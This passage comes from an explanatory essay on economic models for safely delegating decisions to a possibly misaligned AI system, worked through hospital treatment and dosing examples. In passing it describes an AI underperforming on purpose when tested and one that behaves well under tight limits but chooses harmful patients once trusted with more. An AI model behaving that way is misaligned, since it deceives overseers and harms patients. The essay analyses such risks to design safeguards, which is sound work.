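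Giving the system fewer inputs doesn't help if the remaining ones could still be decisive. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the frontier depends only on the bounds, and that an input with two possible values can do as much good or harm as one with millions. If a single blood marker separates the 400 beneficiaries from everyone else, giving it to a system with the wrong objective is as dangerous as giving that system a complete set of scans.

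### Inputs that can reveal success but not harm

Now suppose the hospital finds inputs with bounds of 1/3 and 1. Some values may indicate certain success, but no value indicates a chance of success below one in three. The system can then be certain about only a limited number of patients. If x patients are sure to benefit, at least a third of the other 900 − x must benefit too, and there are 400 beneficiaries in all:

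x + (900 − x)/3 ≤ 400, so x ≤ 150.

The hospital sets the treatment rate at 150 out of 900, or 1/6. An aligned system finds 150 patients who all benefit, a payoff of +150. A misaligned system looks for the least promising patients, but a third of those still benefit, so its list contains 50 successes and 100 failures and the payoff is −50. Per patient, the best case is 1/6 and the worst is −1/18. With η = 5/8, the value is

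(5/8)(−1/18) + (3/8)(1/6) = 1/36,

or 25 points for the whole group. The hospital has given up more than half of the possible gain, but each point it puts at risk now buys three points of possible gain instead of one.

Restricting the inputs on both sides gives a worse payoff whether the system is aligned or misaligned. If the upper bound is 2/3 and the lower bound is still 1/3, the inputs can at most sort patients into 300 with a two-in-three chance of benefiting and 600 with a one-in-three chance. With 300 places, the aligned system treats 200 patients who benefit and 100 who don't, and the misaligned system treats 100 who benefit and 200 who don't. The payoffs are +100 and −100, compared with +150 and −50.

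The extra restriction backfires because most treatments in this group fail, so the aligned system is useful for finding the exceptions. If it can identify them with certainty, the hospital needs only a few places to get the benefit, which leaves a misaligned system only a few places to misuse. A misaligned system does its damage by finding patients who are certain to come to harm, and the lower bound prevents that. Fudenberg and Liang prove that in any group with a base rate below 1/2, the hospital should never restrict how clearly the inputs can indicate success, though it may restrict how clearly they can indicate harm.

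Where treatment usually works, the advice reverses. Suppose the inputs for the 40–75 group have bounds of 0 and 3/4. At most 60 patients can then be certain failures, because no more than three quarters of the others can benefit, and it takes 840 patients at that rate to include all 630 beneficiaries. The hospital tells the system to treat 840 patients and leave out 60. An aligned system leaves out 60 patients whom treatment would harm, which raises the payoff from +360 to +420. A misaligned system leaves out 60 of the most promising patients, 45 of whom would have benefited, and the payoff falls to +330, a loss half the size of the possible gain.

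In this group the rate has to be exact, because if 840 were only a maximum, a misaligned system could treat nobody and lose the entire default payoff of 360. A maximum is enough when the default is to treat no one, but the hospital needs a minimum when the default is to treat everyone.

Some inputs are not worth giving to the system. If both bounds lie on the same side of 1/2, the inputs cannot change the right decision for any patient, so they cannot help an aligned system, and a misaligned one can only use them to do harm.

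### Deriving the best lower bound

The lower bound of 1/3 was the best one for η = 5/8. To see why, take any base rate p below 1/2, set the upper bound to 1, and write ℓ for the lower bound. The counting argument above gives the largest share of patients who can be certain successes:

r = (p − ℓ)/(1 − ℓ).

If the hospital treats this share, the best case is r. In the worst case, a share ℓ of the treated patients benefit and 1 − ℓ do not, so the payoff is −r(1 − 2ℓ). The hospital's value is

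V = (1 − η)r − ηr(1 − 2ℓ) = r[1 − 2η(1 − ℓ)].

It is easier to work with x = 1 − ℓ. Substituting gives

V = 1 − (1 − p)/x − 2ηx + 2η(1 − p).

The slope of V with respect to x is (1 − p)/x² − 2η. It falls as x grows, so V is highest where the slope is zero, at x = √((1 − p)/(2η)). The best lower bound is therefore

ℓ = 1 − √((1 − p)/(2η)).

With p = 4/9 and η = 5/8, the fraction under the root is (5/9)/(5/4) = 4/9. Its square root is 2/3, and ℓ is 1/3. The table shows the hospital's results for its 900 younger patients under other lower bounds.

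| Lower bound | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Value at η = 5/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| 1/5 | 275 | +275 | −165 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 150 | +150 | −50 | +25 |
| 3/8 | 100 | +100 | −25 | +22 |
| 4/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the lower bound improves the worst case because the system treats fewer patients and a larger share of them benefit, but it also reduces the number of certain successes. In this example, the hospital loses only 3 of the 25 points by setting the bound slightly too high, at 3/8, but loses all 25 by setting it too low, at 1/5.

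The formula applies only when η is between (1 − p)/2 and 1/(2(1 − p)), which are 0.28 and 0.9 for this group. Below 0.28, it gives a negative number and the hospital should leave the inputs unrestricted. Once η reaches 0.9, ℓ equals the base rate, so the inputs reveal nothing and the hospital stops using the system for this group.

Input restrictions are useful even to a hospital that would use the system without them. At η = 0.4, the system with unrestricted inputs and 400 places is worth 0.6 × 400 − 0.4 × 400 = 80 points. With the best lower bound, 1/6, it treats 300 patients and its value rises to 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 200 = 100 points.

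For base rates above 1/2, the same steps give an upper bound of √(p/(2η)) and a lower bound of 0. In the 40–75 group example, the upper bound of 3/4 is almost exactly the best choice at η = 5/8.

### Which patients to withdraw first

The order in which a more cautious hospital should withdraw groups from the system follows from the tightest restriction it can impose. The lower bound can't exceed the base rate, since some patients must do no better than average. When the bound is just below the base rate, a misaligned system can do hardly any worse than a random draw, which costs (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p per place on average. An aligned system still gains a full point per place. Using the system is worthwhile at some bound only if

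1 − η > η(1 − 2p), which means η < 1/(2(1 − p)).

Fudenberg and Liang add a third group to the two already described, patients over 75 with a base rate of 1/10. Giving a place to a random patient in this group loses 0.8 points on average, so the hospital should stop using the system there once η reaches 0.56, even with the tightest bounds. In the 40–75 group, leaving out a random patient loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, and the cutoff is 0.71. In the youngest group, giving a place to a random patient loses 1/9 of a point, and the cutoff is 0.90.

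The hospital therefore withdraws the system from the oldest patients first, then the middle group, and finally the youngest. With these payoffs, the order depends only on how far each group's base rate is from 1/2. The distance is 0.4 for the oldest, 0.2 for the middle group and 0.06 for the youngest.

The next table shows the best-case gain and worst-case loss, compared with the default, for different combinations of groups and bounds. It assumes 900 patients in each group. The figures follow from the paper's formulas but do not appear in the paper.

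| η | Aged 18–39, base rate 4/9 | Aged 40–75, base rate 7/10 | Over 75, base rate 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +300 / −200 | +227 / −197 | +90 / −90 |
| 0.6 | +165 / −60 | +75 / −40 | default |
| 0.8 | +51 / −9 | default | default |
| 0.9 or more | default | default | default |

At η = 0.4, the hospital risks about 490 points for a possible gain of about 620. At 0.6 it risks about 100 for a possible gain of 240, and at 0.8 it risks 9 for a possible gain of 51. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it gives up the least favourable trades first. If the three groups' inputs could not be restricted, each trade would risk as much as it could gain, and the hospital would drop all three groups together as soon as η passed 1/2.

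The rule is easy to apply, because the hospital needs only the base rates and the payoffs. It also makes sense clinically. Treating no one over 75 is right for nine out of ten of those patients, so a system has little to add. In the youngest group, any single policy is wrong for at least 400 of the 900 patients, so a system could help more.

But the order can change when the payoffs do. Suppose a failed treatment loses 2 points instead of 1, so treatment is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 2/3. The middle group's base rate of 7/10 is now the closest to the threshold. Leaving out a random patient from that group loses 0.1 points, and leaving out one whom treatment would harm gains 2. The cutoffs become about 0.37 for the oldest group, 0.60 for the youngest and 0.95 for the middle group. A hospital that ranked its groups by their distance from 1/2 would withdraw the system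 from the middle group too early. Fudenberg and Liang give a general ranking for unequal payoffs, which divides each group's distance from the threshold by how far its success rate could move in the relevant direction.

### When the system reports probabilities instead

An earlier example used the September 2025 version of the model. In that version, the system reported success rates that had to agree with the base rate, and the hospital treated everyone whose reported rate was at least one half, so the number of places wasn't fixed. With a base rate of 40%, a false report could cause the hospital a loss of 0.6 per patient. Fixing the treatment rate at 40% limits the loss to 0.4 and leaves the best case unchanged.

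Fudenberg and Liang show that the hospital never does better with reported probabilities than with fixed rates. The hospital can set the treatment rate to the share of patients it would have treated after an aligned system's report, and an aligned system can then achieve the same result as it would have with the report. Under a fixed rate, a misaligned system can choose which patients to treat but not how many. The two arrangements are sometimes equally good. If the base rate is 10% and the inputs single out a tenth of the patients, a misaligned system can't get the hospital to treat the other nine tenths, because a success rate of one half among them would imply a base rate of at least 45%.

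The comparison is relevant to any hospital that buys a risk score and treats everyone above a threshold, because the hospital is letting the system determine how many patients to treat. Fixing the number prevents this, but it has a drawback that the model leaves out by assuming the base rate is known. Suppose that only 100 patients in the youngest group would benefit from treatment this year, perhaps because a different strain of a disease is circulating. An aligned system that must fill exactly 150 places would have to treat at least 50 patients who would be harmed by treatment, whereas a truthful risk score would have flagged only 100 patients.

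### Can anyone certify the bounds?

A hospital can enforce a treatment rate by counting treatments, but it has no comparable way to check what a scan can reveal. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the hospital can choose its bounds freely, and they compare this to the freedom economists usually grant the designer of an information structure. Every improvement on the one-for-one trade depends on this assumption.

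Random noise can enforce bounds, as an earlier example showed, but they are the wrong kind. To guarantee a lower bound of 1/3 for the younger group, the hospital would have to replace the scans of three quarters of the patients with scans drawn at random. A scan that used to indicate certain failure would then indicate a success rate of 3/4 × 4/9 = 1/3, and one that used to indicate certain success would indicate only 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12. With 400 places, an aligned system would treat about 233 patients who benefit and 167 who don't, for a payoff of +67. A misaligned system would treat about 133 who benefit and 267 who don't, for a payoff of −133.

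The hospital would risk two points for each point it might gain, which is worse than leaving the scans alone and cutting the number of places to 67. Noise pulls every indicated success rate towards the base rate. When the base rate is below 1/2, this weakens an aligned system more than a misaligned one, and when it is above 1/2, it weakens a misaligned system more. Uniform noise is therefore a poor substitute for the one-sided restriction that the theory supports.

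Coarser inputs don't solve the problem either. Unless a large share of patients have the same input value, the base rate doesn't guarantee that any of them will benefit. If 750 of the 900 younger patients have the same test result, at least 250 of them, or 1/3, must benefit, because the other 150 patients can account for at most 150 of the 400 beneficiaries. There is no such guarantee for those 150, and a misaligned system would fill its 150 places with them if they were all going to come to harm. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that future work could derive bounds from statistical properties of the inputs, such as how many values they can take. But their own results show that two values are enough for the worst case, so a bound based on the number of values would need some further assumption.

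The hospital would like a test that rarely gives a false positive but misses many beneficiaries. A test that flags 150 of the 400 beneficiaries and nobody else has both properties, since a third of the unflagged patients would still benefit. However, the hospital would normally learn that a test has these properties by running a trial and recording the outcomes of flagged and unflagged patients. It could then treat the flagged patients without the system.

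The bounds are useful only to a hospital that knows how much its inputs can reveal but not what each value means. This is unusual, but medical knowledge could sometimes make it possible. Doctors who can't read the scans might still be confident that some show a blockage the treatment will clear, and that none can rule out a benefit. A panel of specialists could use such knowledge to set rough limits on how much an input can reveal, but those limits would be judgements and could be wrong.

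Testing the system won't prove that the bounds hold. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study AI agents whose preferences, feasible actions and information are all unknown to the designer. In their model, an agent can hide a capability but can't fake one it lacks. Suppose the hospital gives the system old scans and asks it to predict which treatments failed. If the system identifies a set of patients with a success rate of 5%, the claimed lower bound of 1/3 is false. If it finds no such set, the scans may be uninformative, or the system may be underperforming on purpose. Having independent analysts attempt the same task would provide better evidence, although they might miss a pattern that a more capable system could find.

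The system may also have information that didn't come from the hospital. A postcode or a rare combination of diagnoses could let it connect a patient to other records, and the limits on what the hospital supplies would then be a poor guide to what the system can work out.

The treatment rate limits the damage if the bounds are wrong. Suppose the hospital gives the system 150 places because it believes the lower bound is 1/3, but the inputs can in fact identify cases that are certain to fail. The worst case is then −150 instead of −50. At η = 5/8, using the system still beats the default as long as the true lower bound is above 1/5. A sensible hospital would first choose a number of places small enough that it could tolerate a failure in every one, and would treat any restriction on inputs as extra protection that might not hold.

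### Is full hostility too strong?

The case for restricting inputs depends on a misaligned system seeking out the patients whom treatment will harm. The billing system from the first example does this because failed treatments bring in more follow-up work, but many other systems would not. Suppose the realistic worst case is a system that ignores outcomes and fills its places at random. With unrestricted inputs and 400 places, an aligned system gains 400 and a random one loses about 44. At η = 5/8, the value is +122, compared with +46 if the hospital restricts the inputs and offers 150 places. Guarding against a system that seeks out harm would therefore lose the hospital more than half of the value.

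Bergemann and colleagues model misalignment differently and reach the opposite advice about inputs. In their applications, the designer wants an action to match the circumstances, but the agent's target differs from that by a fixed amount, the bias, whose size and direction the designer may not know. The loss is the square of the error. Suppose the right dose of a drug varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10 mg. Giving everyone the average dose then has an expected loss of 100. A system with perfect information and a bias of 6 mg gives every patient 6 mg too much, for a loss of 36. If its inputs explain only half of the variance, the expected loss is 50 + 36 = 86. As long as the system can choose any dose, withholding useful inputs increases the expected loss whatever the bias is.

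If the hospital doesn't know the bias, the expected loss from it is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the hospital's beliefs about it. An average of 3 mg with a standard deviation of 4 mg adds 9 + 16 = 25 to the expected loss. Bergemann and colleagues connect the first component to how well aligned a training method's systems are on average, and the second to how well people understand what the method will produce. A system that is slightly biased on average but hard to understand can therefore cause a larger expected loss than one with a larger but known bias.

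A fixed treatment rate also works better when the system is biased rather than hostile. Suppose a system scores patients exactly as the hospital does but gets a bonus of 2 points for every treatment. It values a success at 3 and a failure at 1, so if it could choose how many patients to treat, it would treat all 900 younger patients, for a payoff of −100 to the hospital. If it must treat exactly 400, it can't earn extra bonuses by adding patients, so it picks the 400 who benefit. The payoff is then +400, the same as with an aligned system. The fixed rate removes the harm from a bias towards treating too many people, whereas it only reduces the stakes with a hostile system. If the hospital's main worry is a vendor that profits from volume, it should fix the number of treatments and give the system the best inputs available.

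The model also allows only one round of decisions, whereas a real hospital would see the outcomes and soon notice 100 failures in 150 places. Fudenberg and Liang leave repeated decisions to future work. Tian's *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) develops a general framework for them, in which evidence from monitoring can change what the system may do later. The prospect of losing its permissions could deter a misaligned system from choosing the wrong patients. It could also lead such a system to choose the right patients while it has 15 places and the wrong ones once it has 150, so the hospital should set each new limit at a number of failures it could bear, however good the record so far.

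## Deciding whether to delegate and which actions to permit

Limits on inputs and numbers suit a system that picks patients for a single treatment. A system that sets doses or runs a clinic's purchasing has many more options, so the principal has to decide which kinds of decision to hand over, if any, and which actions to permit within each.

Herrmann and colleagues address the first question, and theirs is the only main paper discussed here that is about AI. Their principal is an ordinary Bayesian who assigns probabilities to the agent's values, accuracy and reach. They distinguish universal delegation, a willingness to hand over any decision, from context-specific delegation, which covers one kind of decision.

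### Handing over every decision

Suppose first that the system shares the hospital's objective and faces the same decisions, so only its beliefs differ. The hospital should be willing to hand over every decision exactly when, for every quantity X and every number t,

E[X | the system expects X to be at least t] ≥ t.

Whenever the hospital learns that the system's expected value is at least t, the hospital's own expected value must also be at least t. Kevin Dorst and colleagues, who proved the result in 2021, call this condition total trust.

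Even a slight overestimate of the chance of success will lead to the wrong decision at some penalty for failure. Suppose the system estimates that some patients have a 60% chance of benefiting from treatment, but only 55% of them do. If a success gains 1 point and a failure loses 1 point, treatment is worthwhile above 50%, so the mistake is harmless. If a failure loses 1.4 points instead, treatment is worthwhile only above about 58%. The system still treats these patients, and the hospital loses 0.08 points per patient on average.

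If the system's values may also differ, the requirement is stronger. Once the hospital has learned the system's beliefs and values, it must agree with the system's preference between any two actions. To see why, suppose the system might be the billing system from the first example, which would choose action b where the hospital would choose a. Suppose also that it must decide between two options that have identical results unless it is the billing system, in which case one leads to a and the other to b. The choice matters only in that case, and then the system chooses wrongly, so the hospital would do better to decide for itself, however unlikely it thought the billing system was.

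Few principals will face a decision as contrived as that one. The theorem is a good argument against giving a system open-ended authority, but it is little help in deciding whether to let the system set doses.

### Handing over one kind of decision

In one of the paper's examples, a bet pays 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't. The principal thinks rain has a 50% chance. The agent is badly underconfident, giving rain a 60% chance when it is certain and a 40% chance when it is impossible. At x = 0.5, the principal would break even on average by betting alone, while the agent bets only on wet days and gains 0.25 on average. At x = 0.9, the agent turns down the bet even on wet days, when the principal would accept it if she knew the agent's forecast. But without the agent, she would have turned it down too. She should therefore let the agent handle every bet of this kind, even though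 she disagrees with some of its choices.

Misaligned values can be harmless in the same way. In another of the paper's examples, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. The principal would open it, for an average payoff of 2. The agent first learns one of the two values the box does not hold. An agent with the principal's objective would leave the box shut only if it learned that the value was not 8, which raises the average payoff to 2.33.

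The agent in the example also has a private payoff from opening the box, either +4 or −3 with equal probability. At +4 it always opens the box, so the average is 2. At −3 it opens the box only after ruling out the −5, and the average is 1.83. The overall average is 1.92, so the principal should decide for herself. (The paper reaches the same verdict, but its total for the agent leaves out two gains and makes the agent look worse than it is.)

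This conclusion is sensitive to the principal's beliefs about the agent, though. An agent whose private payoff is between −1.5 and +1 makes exactly the same choices as an aligned one, and misalignment does no harm unless it changes a choice. The principal should delegate if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the agent's payoff is in that range.

An agent's reach, meaning the options it has access to, can matter more than its accuracy or values. Suppose a principal meets three kinds of gamble equally often. One is worth 2 on average, one is worth 0, and she declines the third, so she averages 0.67. An agent with the same beliefs and values meets these three and two better kinds, worth 2.5 and 5, all equally often, and averages 1.9. She would gain from delegating even if the agent had a conflict of interest because it charged a fee of 1.2 per decision. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge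 that reach can also do great harm if the agent has access to much worse options.

### Choosing the permitted actions

A principal can restrict an agent by announcing a delegation set, which is the list of actions the agent may take. The agent then observes the circumstances and takes the permitted action it likes best. The economist Bengt Holmström began the study of delegation sets in 1977. A trust region similarly restricts advice by limiting the beliefs that a report can produce. The delegation papers discussed below are about managers, regulators and teachers, but their mathematics applies to any agent that fits the assumptions.

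Suppose a dosing system always aims for 20 mg more than the right dose. The hospital knows this bias, and it knows that right doses are spread evenly between 0 and 100 mg. The hospital's loss is the squared error in the dose. If the hospital permits every dose, the loss is 20² = 400 for each patient.

Now suppose the hospital caps doses at c. Every patient who needs more than c − 20 gets exactly c, so the best cap equals the average need of those patients. Their needs run from c − 20 to 100 and average (c + 80)/2, which equals c when c is 80. With this cap the expected loss falls to about 293. Also forbidding some doses in the middle wouldn't reduce the loss further when needs are evenly spread and the bias is constant, so the best set of permitted doses is an unbroken range.

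### When the system's second choice is unknown

The calculation assumes that a system denied its favourite dose takes the nearest permitted one. Alonso and colleagues drop that assumption. Their principal knows how circumstances are distributed and which dose the system favours for each patient, but not whether a system denied that dose will take the next permitted dose above or below it. The principal chooses the set of permitted doses with the highest worst-case expected payoff.

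In the earlier dosing example, the system would have given 80 mg but could choose only 100 mg or a dose of up to 60 mg. Suppose the patient needs 60 mg. Without the gap in permitted doses, the system would give 80 mg, an error of 20 mg. With the gap, it might give 60 mg, which corrects the bias completely, or 100 mg, which increases the error to 40 mg.

Filling a gap in the permitted doses never lowers the guarantee. The hospital's payoff falls as the dose moves away from the right one in either direction, so a dose inside the gap can't be worse for the patient than both edges. If the system's favourite dose is inside the gap, the worst case is that it chooses the worse edge. Filling the gap lets it choose its favourite instead, which is at least as good as that edge. With several dimensions, such as dose and length of treatment, the same reasoning supports permitting a convex set, which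 contains every point on the straight line between any two permitted actions.

The argument applies to each patient separately, so it doesn't depend on how common each kind of patient is. McGovern and colleagues note that the result still holds if the distribution of circumstances is also unknown.

A cautious hospital can still choose a useful cap when the system adjusts one dimension of treatment, but with two dimensions it may have to choose between permitting everything the system might want and permitting nothing. An example from Alonso and colleagues can describe a system that adjusts both the dose and the length of a standard treatment. Patients call for adjustments in every direction equally, and the hospital always wants a fixed fraction λ of the adjustment the system wants. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the system's preferred adjustments are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1. If the hospital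 knows that the system always takes the nearest permitted treatment, it should permit adjustments up to a radius of 0.43. If it doesn't know how the system ranks treatments, it should permit everything the system might want, or no adjustment if λ is instead below 1/2.

The reason is that a limit on the dose can lead the system to change the length too. The hospital would never itself choose an adjustment larger than 0.6, yet at λ = 0.6 it should permit adjustments up to 1. Alonso and colleagues also find that if the two sides agree on enough dimensions, the principal should leave every dimension unrestricted. This is a useful warning against placing many restrictions on a complicated task, but it assumes that the principal knows the system's favourite action for every case, which is a lot to know about a new AI system.

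### When the circumstances are unknown

He and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumptions. Their principal knows the agent's bias, b, and knows that a restricted agent takes the permitted action nearest its favourite. The right action lies between 0 and 1, but the principal does not know how often each value will arise. It chooses the rule with the smallest maximum regret. Perfect knowledge would reduce the loss to zero in every case, so regret here is the expected squared error.

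No fixed set of permitted doses can guarantee a loss below the smaller of b² and 1/4. If the set contains any dose x that the system might want, a patient whose right dose is x − b could get the full excess b, for a loss of b². The alternative is a set from which the system always picks the same dose. The best such dose is 1/2, with a worst-case loss of 1/4. The hospital may as well permit everything when b is below 1/2 and fix the dose when b is above it. The 80 mg cap in the earlier example reduced the average loss from 400 to 293 but did not reduce the worst-case loss, since a patient who needs 10 mg still gets 30, for a loss of 400.

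The hospital can guarantee a lower maximum expected loss by randomising. Suppose b = 1/2, or 50 mg on a scale that runs to 100. For each patient, the hospital fixes the dose at 25 mg with probability 1/3, and otherwise lets the system choose any dose from 50 to 100 mg. If the patient needs nothing, the loss is 25² = 625 from the fixed dose and 50² = 2,500 from the system's choice. If the patient needs 100 mg, the losses are 75² = 5,625 and 0. The expected loss is 1,875 in both cases, and no patient has a higher one, whereas the best fixed set can only guarantee a maximum of 2,500. Randomising helps because the fixed dose and the system's choice have their largest losses for different patients.

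The best random rule has three parts. A default dose a₀ is always available. The rule always excludes the doses between a₀ and 2b − a₀. Above this gap, the system sometimes gets a further range of doses, with a floor and ceiling that the hospital draws at random. The default is

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)),

and the largest expected loss is a₀².

The formula comes from three conditions. If patients who need a dose θ receive doses with mean μ and variance τ, the expected loss is (μ − θ)² + τ.

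1. The system must have no reason to treat a patient as needier than they are. As long as μ is below the system's favourite, θ + b, a higher average dose is tempting. The rule has to attach more variance to it, which the system also dislikes. This requires τ′ = 2(θ + b − μ)μ′, where the dash means the rate of change as θ rises.
2. The loss should be the same for all patients with needs up to 1 − b, because any slack could go towards lowering the maximum. Differentiating the loss and using the first condition gives 2bμ′ − 2(μ − θ) = 0, or μ′ = (μ − θ)/b. The shortfall between the system's favourite and the average dose therefore grows exponentially with θ, at rate 1/b.
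3. Above θ = 1 − b, the system wants more than any patient needs, so further discretion is worthless. Patients there all get the same average dose, 1 − b/2, halfway between the lowest and highest need in the group. The shortfall at θ = 1 − b is then b/2.

The shortfall shrinks from b/2 to (b/2)e^(1 − 1/b) as we work back to θ = 0. Subtracting this from b gives a₀. A patient with θ = 0 always gets the default, with no variance, so the loss is a₀².

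The next table applies the formula to doses from 0 to 100 mg.

| Bias | Best fixed set | Largest loss, fixed set | Default and gap in the random rule | Largest expected loss, random rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | everything | 100 | 10.0 mg, almost no gap | 100 |
| 25 mg | everything | 625 | 24.4 mg, gap to 25.6 | 594 |
| 50 mg | everything, or 50 mg only | 2,500 | 40.8 mg, gap to 59.2 | 1,665 |
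| 75 mg | 50 mg only | 2,500 | 48.1 mg, gap to 101.9 | 2,317 |

Randomising reduces the largest loss by a third when the bias is 50 mg, but by only 5% at 25 mg and hardly at all at 10 mg, so a hospital with a slightly biased system need not randomise.

To prove that no rule does better, He and colleagues find a distribution of needs under which every rule has an expected loss of at least a₀². Under this distribution, for any θ up to 1 − b, patients who need more than θ need θ + b on average. The best cap in the earlier example equaled the average need of the patients it affected. Here that is true of every cap the hospital might consider, so the hospital gains nothing by moving the cap.

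If the hospital knows only that the system's bias is upward and at most b, the rule calculated for b is still optimal, even if the bias varies from patient to patient.

### Using a lottery in practice

The range above the gap can shrink to a single dose. Under the paper's equations, one optimal rule for a bias of 50 mg permits only 40.8 mg for about 32% of patients. For the rest, the hospital also permits one other dose, drawn at random from 59 to 159 mg, with lower doses more likely.

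To use an optimal rule in this case, a hospital has to permit doses above 100 mg, such as 159 mg, even though nobody needs more than 100. All the optimal rules give a patient who needs 100 mg an average of 75 mg, with a standard deviation of 32 mg. If every dose were between 40.8 and 100 mg and the average were 75, the standard deviation could be at most 29 mg. A hospital that refuses to exceed 100 mg has to accept a weaker guarantee, such as the 1,875 of the simple mixture.

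He and colleagues also describe a version that more closely resembles an approval process. The principal randomly draws and announces the floor of the higher range. The agent then either keeps the default or requests the higher range, and a second lottery determines whether it gets it. They compare this to companies in which a project keeps its routine budget until it passes a review that allows a much larger one.

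The guarantee holds only on average over the lottery's draws, so it fails if anyone can choose the case after seeing the draw. An AI system that could resubmit the same patient until it drew a generous range would undo the randomisation. The hospital would have to make one draw per patient and keep to it. It would also have to explain to patients why a lottery influenced their dose, which may be difficult.

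### Why the permitted sets differ

The gap depends on the hospital knowing the system's second choice. For a patient who needs nothing, the system would choose 50 mg. The edges of the gap, 40.8 and 59.2 mg, are equally far from 50, so a system that takes the nearest dose will never choose a dose above the gap over the default. If the hospital doesn't know how the system ranks other doses, it can't rule out the system choosing whatever alternative the lottery offers, even 159 mg. Under the single-alternative rule, the expected loss for this patient could then reach about 6,665, compared with 2,500 if every dose were permitted.

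The gap is also valuable only because the hospital doesn't know how common such patients are. If needs were known to be evenly spread, a plain cap would be better, because holding some patients below the level the system would choose would help them but harm others more. When the distribution is unknown, every patient could turn out to need nothing, so the hospital has to protect such patients as if there were no other kind.

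Randomising, however, doesn't depend on the gap. The simple mixture of a fixed 25 mg and a free choice from 50 to 100 mg uses only unbroken ranges. If a system likes doses less the further they are from its favourite in either direction, it will choose its favourite when the range includes it and the nearest end when it doesn't. The guarantee of 1,875 therefore holds even if the hospital knows neither the distribution of needs nor the system's second choices. That preserves about three quarters of the total improvement from 2,500 to 1,665 when the system's ranking of doses is ambiguous. For an AI system whose preferences the hospital has only partly observed, the simple mixture seems the better choice.

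### One limit for many decisions

All these rules treat each patient separately. More than a decade before the recent papers, Frankel's *Aligned Delegation* (2014) took the worst case over an agent's preferences and proposed linking decisions together. In one example, a school doesn't know whether a teacher is lenient, harsh or something more complicated. If the school fixes how many students get each grade, the teacher can only rank them. Any teacher who wants better students to have higher grades will rank them honestly. Frankel calls this aligned delegation because every possible agent acts as if it shared the principal's preferences.

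When the agent's bias is an unknown constant and its loss is the squared error, a fixed total is better still, because it leaves the agent more flexibility. Suppose three patients need 20, 50 and 80 mg, and the hospital fixes the total at 150 mg. A system with bias b aims to give each patient b mg more than they need, but the total doesn't allow it. Its squared loss is smallest when every dose misses its target by the same amount, so it gives 20, 50 and 80 mg, whatever the value of b. If the patients need 30, 60 and 90 mg instead, each gets 10 mg too little, again whatever the value of b.

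The remaining error comes from guessing the total wrongly, and it shrinks as the number of patients grows. With 100 patients whose needs are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 100 mg, the expected squared error per patient is about 8, compared with 2,500 under full discretion with a bias of 50 mg.

A rule that fixes the total requires a lot of knowledge, including knowledge of the agent's preferences. Frankel points out that it works badly if the agent likes to treat everyone alike or prefers extremes. In the model of Alonso and colleagues, such a rule is worse than not delegating, because the system might give all 150 mg to one patient.

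The hospital also has to know the distribution of needs. If all 100 patients might need 100 mg, a total of 5,000 mg gives each 50, and the loss is 2,500, no better than a fixed dose. McGovern and colleagues show that when the joint distribution is completely unknown, the principal gains nothing by linking decisions and can apply the best single-decision rule to each. Their proof covers losses that add up across decisions and biases that follow a similar pattern in each decision. A hospital with good records of its patients' needs should therefore consider a shared budget, while one opening a new clinic should set limits patient by patient.

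Frankel's ranking rule resembles the fixed treatment rate of Fudenberg and Liang. But all of Frankel's agents, like the principal, prefer higher actions in higher states, whereas a hostile system would rank the patients in reverse order.

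## Weighing the two unknowns separately

A hostile system that ranks patients in reverse order does more harm the better its information is. With exactly 400 places for the 900 patients aged 18 to 39, perfect inputs (ones that identify every beneficiary) give the earlier payoffs of +400 for an aligned system and −400 for a misaligned one. With useless inputs, either system in effect picks at random, so about 178 of the patients it picks benefit and 222 don't, a loss of 44 points. Averaged over all 900 patients, the payoffs are 4/9 and −4/9 with perfect inputs and −4/81 for either system with useless ones.

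An aligned system can always ignore its inputs, so no data can make it do worse than a random list. For the same reason, no data can make a misaligned system do less harm than a random list. Useless data is therefore the worst the hospital can have if the system is aligned and the best it can have if the system is misaligned. With a fixed number of places, the hospital can't tell whether its data is good or bad until it knows the system's objective.

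A joint worst case hides the risk of useless inputs. Fudenberg and Liang compare a best case of +400 with a worst case of −400, and both occur when the inputs are perfect. A hospital that gives the worst case a weight of 0.4 calculates 0.6 × 400 − 0.4 × 400 = +80, the same figure it would get if it were certain that the inputs were perfect and put a 40% probability on misalignment. If the chance of useless inputs is actually 70%, the expected payoff is 0.3 × 80 − 0.7 × 44, or about −7, and the hospital would do better with its default of treating no one.

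Restricting the inputs doesn't change this. With a lower bound of 1/3 and 150 places, the best case is +150 and the worst is −50. Both occur when 150 patients are certain to benefit and the other 750 each have a one-in-three chance. The payoff formulas in the June 2026 version of the paper imply the same for every policy it recommends, though the paper doesn't say so. The model allows a wide range of data, but the recommended policies are judged as if the inputs were as informative as the bounds permit.

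### Four payoffs instead of two

Fudenberg and Liang separate the two unknowns in an appendix to the September 2025 version of their paper. They consider one group with a base rate below 1/3 and a system that reports success rates instead of filling a fixed number of places.

The 900 patients over 75, of whom 90 would benefit, can serve as an example. Suppose 90 patients carry a marker whose relation to success the hospital doesn't know. The system can persuade the hospital to treat the 90 carriers or nobody, because the low base rate rules out any report that would get the other 810 treated. The payoffs are:

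| | Favourable data | Unfavourable data |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned system** | +90 | 0 |
| **Misaligned system** | 0 | −90 |

If every carrier benefits, an aligned system reports this and the hospital gains 90 points. If the marker is uninformative, an aligned system reports that and the hospital treats no one. A misaligned system does its damage when no carrier benefits, by reporting that all of them do. When every carrier does benefit, any treatment it prompted would help people, so it reports that the marker is useless, and the hospital's payoff is 0.

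Fudenberg and Liang give unfavourable data a weight of β and favourable data a weight of 1 − β. The payoff is then 90(1 − β) with an aligned system and −90β with a misaligned one. They prove that the best available combinations of the two payoffs still lie on a straight line. It runs from the default, where both payoffs are 0, to the point where the payoffs per patient are (1 − β)p with an aligned system and −βp with a misaligned one.

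Adding the alignment probability gives a simple rule that is not in the appendix. The hospital's overall value is

90[α(1 − β) − (1 − α)β] = 90(α − β),

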